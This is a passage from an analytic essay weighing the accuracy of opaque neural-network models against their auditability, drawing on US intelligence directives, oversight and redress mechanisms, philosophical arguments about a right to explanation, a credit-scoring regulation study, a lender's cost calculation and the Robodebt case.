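Directive 203 defines "likely" as 55–80% and "very likely" as 80–95%. An analyst can report a network's score of 0.78 as "likely" only if the network is well calibrated, and retraining it with a new random seed might change the score enough to change the word. The analyst must separately explain how sound the basis for the judgement is, which the score does not show. Confidence levels are meant to convey this, but according to the National Intelligence University, analysts and agencies have used them inconsistently because the directive did not define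 them.

McMahon, a senior intelligence analyst, examines two of the nine standards, the separation of evidence from judgement and the analysis of alternatives. The paper concerns generative AI, but its main example also applies to scores. A surveillance team reports that a suspect drove through stop lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. A tool that reports only that the suspect drove "evasively" replaces the facts with an interpretation. The tool would have to give the facts, then the interpretation, then a source explaining why such driving can indicate an attempt to escape surveillance. If a later report showed that someone else was driving, the tool would have to revise its conclusion.

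A score of 0.8 for a hidden link is even less informative than "evasively", because it doesn't describe any behaviour. McMahon argues that an analyst must be able to explain how a tool reached its result, and proposes an amendment to Directive 203 that would require analysts to rely on their own independent judgement. This rule is sensible but may be hard to follow, since McMahon cites studies in which office workers let an AI tool's judgement replace their own.

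An agency could avoid much of the difficulty by using a network only to suggest where to look. If the network flags a possible link between A and D, an analyst could search for a shared address or a payment and cite that evidence instead of the score. The Warwick team similarly mentions the possibility of adding link detection to its model to find hidden ties. The suggested link could then enter the model as a weak starting value, which a reviewer could remove to see what changed. Still, analysts who look only where the network suggests may find harmless coincidences and miss a better lead elsewhere.

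The two directives cover only analytic products, and Directive 206 covers only certain products that go to readers outside the agency. A score used only to decide whose phone records an analyst reads first may never appear in one. No one would then have to cite its sources or state its uncertainty, even though it could have serious consequences for the person.

### How well do these models work?

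No public figures described here show how accurately an agency's deployed model, of any type, identifies terrorists or spies. Shenvi and colleagues used synthetic data based on the kinds of data that security services have. Their sensitivity tests showed that changing the parameters had the intended effect, but not that the warnings would be right.

Research on criminal networks can partly substitute for evidence from intelligence agencies, and it suggests that the field is less advanced than talk of AI implies. According to George Mason University, most existing methods treat a criminal network as a single set of links, with no information about the people, and use simple, decades-old tools. The university's project summary says that graph neural networks show great promise but gives no accuracy figures for them.

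The data may limit both kinds of model. Shenvi and colleagues recount Malcolm Sparrow's 1991 warning that the most valuable channels in such networks are likely to be seldom used, that the networks' boundaries are unclear, and that data are often missing for a reason. Someone who hides a contact removes a link that message passing relies on. If the agency never saw the link between C and D in the toy network, D's score would be zero whatever A had done.

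False alarms are a bigger problem here than in predicting violent crime, because terrorist attacks are much rarer. If 100 of 1,000,000 people are planning an attack, and a model flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else, about one flag in 112 is correct. Agencies usually start with people who are already under suspicion, which improves these odds, but they still have few confirmed outcomes to test a model on. A bank can wait to see which borrowers default, while an agency that arrests someone early may never learn whether that person would have attacked.

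The better-documented uses of deep networks are in perception. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, describes Maven, a military project that detects objects in images and video. The Defense Department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, including target recognition and AI agents. A network that finds vehicles in satellite images replaces or assists a person looking at the pictures, as with photographs of damaged cars in insurance. An analyst can check the image, but has nothing comparable to look at when a network infers a hidden link between two people.

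### Audits under Directive 505

In January 2025 ODNI issued Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence*, which requires the agencies' AI to be "auditable for performance and compliance". Each agency must periodically audit its own AI in a way that its staff can review and verify, and must enter every model in a central registry. The directive's definition of AI is probably broad enough to cover the Warwick model as well as neural networks.

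Several provisions would help an analyst who doubts a score. Staff must be able to challenge, reject or replace an AI system's findings. Agencies must keep data traceable from input to output "to the maximum extent practicable" and, where relevant, design AI so that analysts can comply with Directives 203 and 206. People who receive data that AI has produced or substantially influenced should be told so, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. This partly answers McMahon's concern that analysts may not know AI shaped the material they use.

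The requirements leave agencies considerable discretion. For a graph neural network, an agency could argue that tracing a score to individual records is not practicable. Agencies can also waive minimum risk practices, but must report each waiver to the intelligence community's chief AI officer within three days. The directive does not require an audit by someone outside the agency.

A statute gives audits a firmer basis. According to the text on congress.wiki, it requires the Director of National Intelligence to set policies on how agencies should audit models "as necessary" and what documents auditors should receive. It also requires minimum documentation for models bought from outside companies. Congress did not specify who the auditors are or whether they get the weights, the training data or only the outputs, and this access determines how much they can establish. The statute also calls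 for benchmarks for common uses, such as translation and object detection and recognition. It does not mention predicting links between people, where benchmarks are harder to build because the true network is unknown.

### The push for speed in 2026

Directive 505 took its minimum risk practices from a memorandum that President Biden issued in October 2024. President Trump replaced that memorandum on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, the new memorandum also replaced "associated guidance". It is unclear how much of Directive 505 still applies as written. The duty to set audit policies remains because it comes from a statute, which a president can't repeal by memorandum.

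The new memorandum orders agencies to adopt AI faster. It also directs officials to write new governance policy for AI in national security systems, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies* describes oversight linked to civil liberties, privacy, reliability and accountability, but the privacy group EPIC calls the memorandum's language on rights and privacy lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The governance policy will matter more than this language because it can specify what records an agency must keep.

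Agencies have already started to reorganise. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that the CIA has since opened an office to deal with technology companies, and that the National Security Agency planned a new centre for AI. Ratcliffe's plan to experiment and correct course makes auditability more important, since an agency can correct only the errors it finds. Buying more from companies could also add commercial secrecy to state secrecy.

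### Who can check, and who can object

Most checks take place inside the government. ODNI reviews samples of analytic products against Directive 203 and reports the findings to Congress. Analysts who suspect bias or political pressure can go to an ombudsman. They could point to a starting value in a Warwick-type model that someone had raised without good reason. If the agency used a network instead, they could show that a score looked wrong, but would need the training data and code to find out why.

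Inspectors general investigate the agencies and can usually see classified records. The CIA's director can stop an inspector general's audit to protect vital national security interests, but must then tell the congressional intelligence committees why. The committees can demand documents and restrict funding, although few of their members or staff could test a graph neural network. Because these overseers, unlike the public, can get classified information, the type of model makes a large difference to them.

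Judges also see some of the evidence. In Britain, a government minister and an independent judge must both approve the kind of surveillance that could feed the Warwick model, and both must be convinced that it is necessary and proportionate. An application based on a Warwick-type model could list the suspect's apparent tasks and the evidence for each, but with an application based on a deep network's score, the judge would need separate evidence or would have to trust the score.

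A person under suspicion can rarely contest their score, because the agency does not normally tell them it exists. If they do find out and sue, they may be unable to prove that the score affected them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was certain to do so. Even a criminal defendant who learns of secret surveillance usually can't see the material behind it, because a judge can review that material without the defence.

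Publishing a simpler model might not help this person much, because they would also need to see the data in their file, and an agency has good reason to hide its sources. In 2022 President Biden set up a redress procedure for people in certain foreign countries, which ODNI implements through a separate directive on signals intelligence. People can complain without proving that an agency collected their data, and officials with access to secret records investigate. The officials can order the agency to correct any violation, but the complainant gets the same standard reply whether or not they find one, and it doesn't reveal whether there was any surveillance.

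## When would a gain in accuracy justify less auditability?

In credit scoring and criminal justice, the best readable models often predict about as well as more complex ones. When a deep network is clearly more accurate, an institution has to decide whether the gain justifies using a model that is harder for outsiders to check. Philosophers have argued both sides of this question, and economists have tried to determine what regulators should allow.

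### The case for accepting opacity

One argument for accepting opaque models comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they were right to do so because experience showed that it was effective. A plausible explanation can also do harm. Surgeons long removed as much of the breast as possible because a theory of cancer implied that this would prevent recurrence, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, a hospital should test a model for one specific use, allow it only for that use, and prefer the most accurate model even if nobody can explain it.

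Critics and defenders of opaque models draw different lessons from a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It was more accurate than its rivals, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Patients could have died if a hospital had used these predictions to decide whom to send home. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change the weight on asthma. Defenders of opaque models answer that the network was right about patients who get the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a decision it hadn't been tested on.

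In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the charge that putting interpretability ahead of accuracy is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that patients benefit only if doctors use a model's output well, so a preference for accurate black boxes could also lead to deaths.

The medical argument applies less well to lending. Researchers in a drug trial also follow the patients who did not get the drug, but a lender has no repayment record for the applicants it refused. Courts similarly cannot observe what detained defendants would have done if released. Testing is therefore worst at detecting mistaken refusals and detentions, the errors that most harm the person being assessed.

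Pedeferri's *Against Interpretability* (2021) summarises a different argument, by the philosopher Maya Krishnan. She objects that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it for another purpose, such as preventing discrimination. If a bank can achieve that purpose by testing, it may not need to interpret the model. This is a useful correction, but testing can miss a reversal that nobody suspects, and it doesn't give a refused applicant a reason.

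In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold machines to a higher standard than they hold people. A loan officer can give reasons for a refusal, but the real cause may be a first impression that the officer never noticed. Zerilli and colleagues think machines should give the kind of reasons people give one another, without having to account for their inner workings.

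In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill replies that although people are opaque, they are opaque in stable and similar ways. Human prejudice is fairly predictable, but networks trained on different data may discriminate in new ways that nobody knows to look for.

When a bank replaces a scorecard with a network, the network should be compared with the scorecard, not with a loan officer. The scorecard is easier to check than either a person or a network, so replacing it makes decisions about applicants harder to check, even if the network is as transparent as a person. Comparing a network with a person is fairer where no classical model exists, as with photographs of damaged cars.

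### Why the basis of a decision should be open to judgement

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that for most legal purposes someone must be able to judge whether the basis for a model's decisions is acceptable, which takes more than a description of the model. They distinguish inscrutable models, whose rules people can't understand even with full access, from nonintuitive ones, whose rules may be clear but rest on patterns that make no obvious sense.

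A scorecard might deduct ten points from everyone who applies on a Tuesday. Anyone reading the scorecard can see this rule but can't tell whether Tuesday applicants are really riskier, whether the day is a proxy for shift work, or whether the pattern is an accident of the data. Selbst and Barocas therefore want institutions to document how they developed a model, including the alternatives they rejected and the constraints they faced. A bank can keep such records for a network too, but a reviewer would have to discover the strange rule in the network before asking about it.

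In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh argues that people affected by decisions need to be able to put their interests to decision-makers, plan around the rules and get mistakes corrected. Vredenburgh calls this "informed self-advocacy". In institutions that people can't realistically avoid, their interest in it supports a right to explanation if explanations are necessary to protect that interest and the burden of providing them is tolerable.

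Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to show why a piece of evidence may not be enough for someone to contest a decision. Behm applied for several low-skill jobs, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants with the same information would not have known they had grounds to complain without also hearing why the employers thought the test was relevant.

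To keep the burden tolerable, Vredenburgh asks only for a high-level description of the rules and the reasons for them. For a neural network, the institution could fit a simpler model that approximates it and describe the simpler model. This is the weakest step, because Vredenburgh also requires explanations to be true, and the approximation can be wrong about the applicant who asks. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply the explanations such a right calls for, and would judge the systems by their outcomes. The institution could also satisfy the right by using a readable model instead of a neural network, but it would then give up any accuracy the network would have added.

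Cordasco and Véliz think requiring explanations sometimes sacrifices too much accuracy. If decision-makers, human or machine, have to discover the right criteria as they go, a duty to give reliable and verifiable reasons makes their decisions worse. They conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may require one in particular cases. Their objection is weaker in consumer lending, where interpretable models often lose little accuracy and the law already requires reasons.

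Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, proposes that institutions should avoid systems that leave people merely checking a machine's output, but can use opaque systems to support decisions that people can explain. For example, a network could pick out refused applications that deserve a second look, and an underwriter could then decide each one for stated reasons.

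### Simple models or targeted explanations?

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) treat the choice as a problem of delegation. A lender builds a credit model, and a regulator with somewhat different aims oversees it. The regulator can't take in the whole model and sees only a summary, a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few variables.

The regulator has two options. It can allow only simple linear models, which it can control completely, or it can allow any model and prescribe the coefficients of the summary. Under the second policy, the lender keeps every pattern that the summary leaves out:

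adjusted prediction = lender's prediction − lender's summary + regulator's summary

Suppose the lender's model gives an applicant an 82% chance of repaying. The summary of that model gives the same applicant 80%, and the regulator's coefficients give 84%. The adjusted prediction is 86%, which passes the 85% cut-off.

Blattner and colleagues prove when the second policy is better for the regulator. Write L for the predictions the lender would ideally make and R for those the regulator would prefer. Complex models are better if

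unexplained part of (L − R) < unexplained part of R

Each side is the average squared error that remains after the best linear fit on the chosen variables. The regulator should allow a complex model if its disagreement with the lender is easier to describe than good credit scoring is. One variable can capture a dispute that is only about how to treat people with home-equity credit lines, but a simple model may be safer if the two disagree about hundreds of combinations of inputs.

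This also determines what the summary should contain. A general-purpose explanation uses the variables that account for most of the model's behaviour, while a targeted one uses those that best reveal the conflict of interest. For a regulator worried about unequal treatment of minorities, the variables that predict who belongs to a minority are more useful than those that predict who will default.

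The theory assumes that the regulator knows how repayment depends on borrowers' characteristics, but a real regulator would often need the lender's data to find out. It also deals with conflicting aims rather than mistakes. A summary focused on racial disparities could easily miss an accidental reversal for people with two missed payments.

### The test on credit card data

Blattner and colleagues tested the idea on about 300,000 American credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They used 518 variables to predict repayment over up to 24 months. The complex model was boosted trees, not a deep network. The simple model and the summaries used five variables each. The researchers estimated minority status from names and addresses. The approval gap below is the majority's approval rate minus the minority rate.

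| Lender's model | Approval gap | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, unconstrained | 4.5 points | 0.0934 |
| Boosted trees, general-purpose summary | 0.9 points | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, targeted summary | About 0 | 0.1031 |
| Linear model with five variables | 1.8 points | 0.1103 |

The targeted summary almost removed the gap, and the constrained trees still predicted better than the simple model. An American regulator now has less legal basis to impose such a constraint on credit card lenders, because the CFPB has dropped the effects test.

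The simple model was a weak baseline, however. A logistic regression on all 518 variables had an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.867 for boosted trees and 0.850 to 0.864 for neural networks. A regression with 518 terms is hard to read, but the result suggests that a carefully built additive model, which the study did not include, might have come close to the trees.

The constraint also removed much of the trees' advantage. A logistic regression using only a commercial credit score had a Brier score of 0.1031, the same as the trees with the targeted summary. The regression isn't a full substitute, because the credit score comes from another company's formula and the study doesn't report the regression's approval gap.

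In a second test, the regulator cared only about a recession. Blattner and colleagues had no repayment records for rejected applicants, so they assumed that all of them would default in a bad economy and none in a good one. The targeted summary reduced the model's error in the bad economy from 0.178 to 0.156, hardly better than the general-purpose summary, and raised its error in the good economy from 0.093 to 0.125. The constrained trees had an average error of 0.131 under the lender's weights for the two states, compared with 0.123 for a five-variable model that the lender could choose freely, so the lender would have preferred the five-variable model.

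In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) call after-the-fact explanations "fool's gold" and want policymakers to openly face the possible loss of accuracy from interpretable models instead of relying on such explanations. This criticism only partly applies to the targeted summary, because the regulator uses it to change the predictions rather than to justify them.

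### What a lender would count

Suppose a lender makes 80,000 loans a year, and a network would reduce the default rate from 5.0% to 4.8%. That avoids 160 defaults. At $4,000 each, the lender saves $640,000 a year.

Now suppose the network has a fault that makes it refuse good applicants whom the old scorecard would have approved. If the lender loses $400 in profit on each, 1,600 wrong refusals cancel the whole year's saving. The result depends on how quickly someone finds the fault. If it affects 400 good applicants a month, the first year looks like this:

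| Time until the lender fixes the fault | Good applicants refused | Lost profit | Saving minus lost profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 400 | $160,000 | $480,000 |
| 4 months | 1,600 | $640,000 | $0 |
| 12 months | 4,800 | $1,920,000 | −$1,280,000 |

A scorecard can have faults too, so only the extra time it takes to find a fault in the network counts against it. If the fault has a one in four chance of occurring each year, each extra month of delay costs $40,000 on average, and the network is still worthwhile if the extra delay is under 16 months.

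Sixteen months may not be long enough, because the lender sees no defaults from applicants it wrongly refused. The lender could approve a random sample of refused applicants and see how many repay. If the network gives 300 of them a 20% risk of default, between about 46 and 74 should default, and fewer than that would suggest that the network is too strict. But with 60 defaults the experiment would cost about $144,000, and the results could take two years. Comparing the network's decisions with the scorecard's is cheaper and could reveal the fault within a month, although someone would still have to work out which model was right.

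The lender's calculation leaves out the harm to the people it refuses. If each pays $600 more for a loan elsewhere, the total cost of the fault rises to $400,000 a month and cancels the year's saving in about seven weeks instead of four months. Some people would lose far more, such as a worker who can't repair the car they need for their job. A complete calculation would also include the network's benefit to people who would otherwise have taken loans they could not repay.

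The lender may also prefer not to look for the fault. In an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, people acting as loan officers could see explanations of an AI's predictions. D3 at Harvard, a research institute, reports that participants' incentives affected how often they avoided the explanations. This effect almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the demographic information. The participants seem to have been avoiding evidence that their profits depended on discrimination.

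### A fault that lasted for years

A known fault can also continue for a long time, as it did in an Australian government system that critics called Robodebt. The system checked for welfare overpayments by dividing each person's yearly income evenly across 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, even when they were out of work and entitled to benefits. Vredenburgh explains that the system produced many false debts because many claimants had seasonal or insecure work.

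The government automated the process in 2016, and by early 2017 people were publicly complaining about false debts. But the government kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019, when it faced a challenge in court. If the lender's fault also lasted 34 months, it would cost $5.4 million in lost profit, three times the $1.8 million saved.

Robodebt shows that institutions don't always correct a bad rule, even one as readable as simple arithmetic. But being able to read the rule helped claimants and their lawyers show that thousands of debts had the same cause. If a network had produced the debts, each person might have proved their own debt wrong without being able to show what was wrong with the system.

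### The conditions that decide a case

An institution should measure a network's gain against the best interpretable model it can build, not against its old scorecard. If a good additive model reduced the lender's default rate to 4.85%, the network would avoid only 40 more defaults than that model, worth $160,000 a year, and the fault would cancel that gain in one month.

The other conditions vary widely between uses:

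| Use | When a wrong result shows | Can the institution undo it? | Who bears it? | Can that person contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a card payment | Within minutes, if the customer responds | Usually | The customer, briefly | Yes, by confirming the payment |
| Refusing a loan | Possibly never, if the applicant would have repaid | Partly, by approving a new application | The applicant | The data more easily than the model |
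| Detaining a defendant | Possibly never, if the defendant would not have reoffended | No, the lost time is gone | The defendant | Yes, but a secret or complex score makes it harder |
| Flagging a hidden link between suspects | Often never | Only if someone finds the error | The suspect | Rarely |

A network is easiest to justify when a bank uses it to block payments, because customers quickly correct its mistakes and the bank can use their answers to improve the model. The case is much weaker for detention decisions, because even a network that was more accurate overall would make some errors that nobody could observe or reverse.

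Good feedback from one population may not apply to another. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity in medicine is a problem when it could keep a model from working reliably on new patients or keep doctors from making good decisions with it. A lender that expands into a new region faces a similar risk, because its past results come from different borrowers.

Who bears the losses from a mistake also matters. An insurer whose network sets total reserves too low may lose its own money, so it has a strong reason to check the network. A lender loses $400 when it wrongly refuses someone, however much the refusal harms that person, so it has too little reason to check unless the law or a regulator gives it more.

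Complaints can partly make up for poor feedback because refused applicants know things about themselves that the lender doesn't. If the lender refuses 400 good applicants each month and one in 50 of them complains, it gets eight complaints in the first month. With a scorecard, staff could check whether all eight people had lost points in the same row. With a network, they would have to compare the files, change the inputs and rerun the model to find a common cause. A lender that wants to use a network should have staff who can do this and who have the authority to suspend the model while they investigate.
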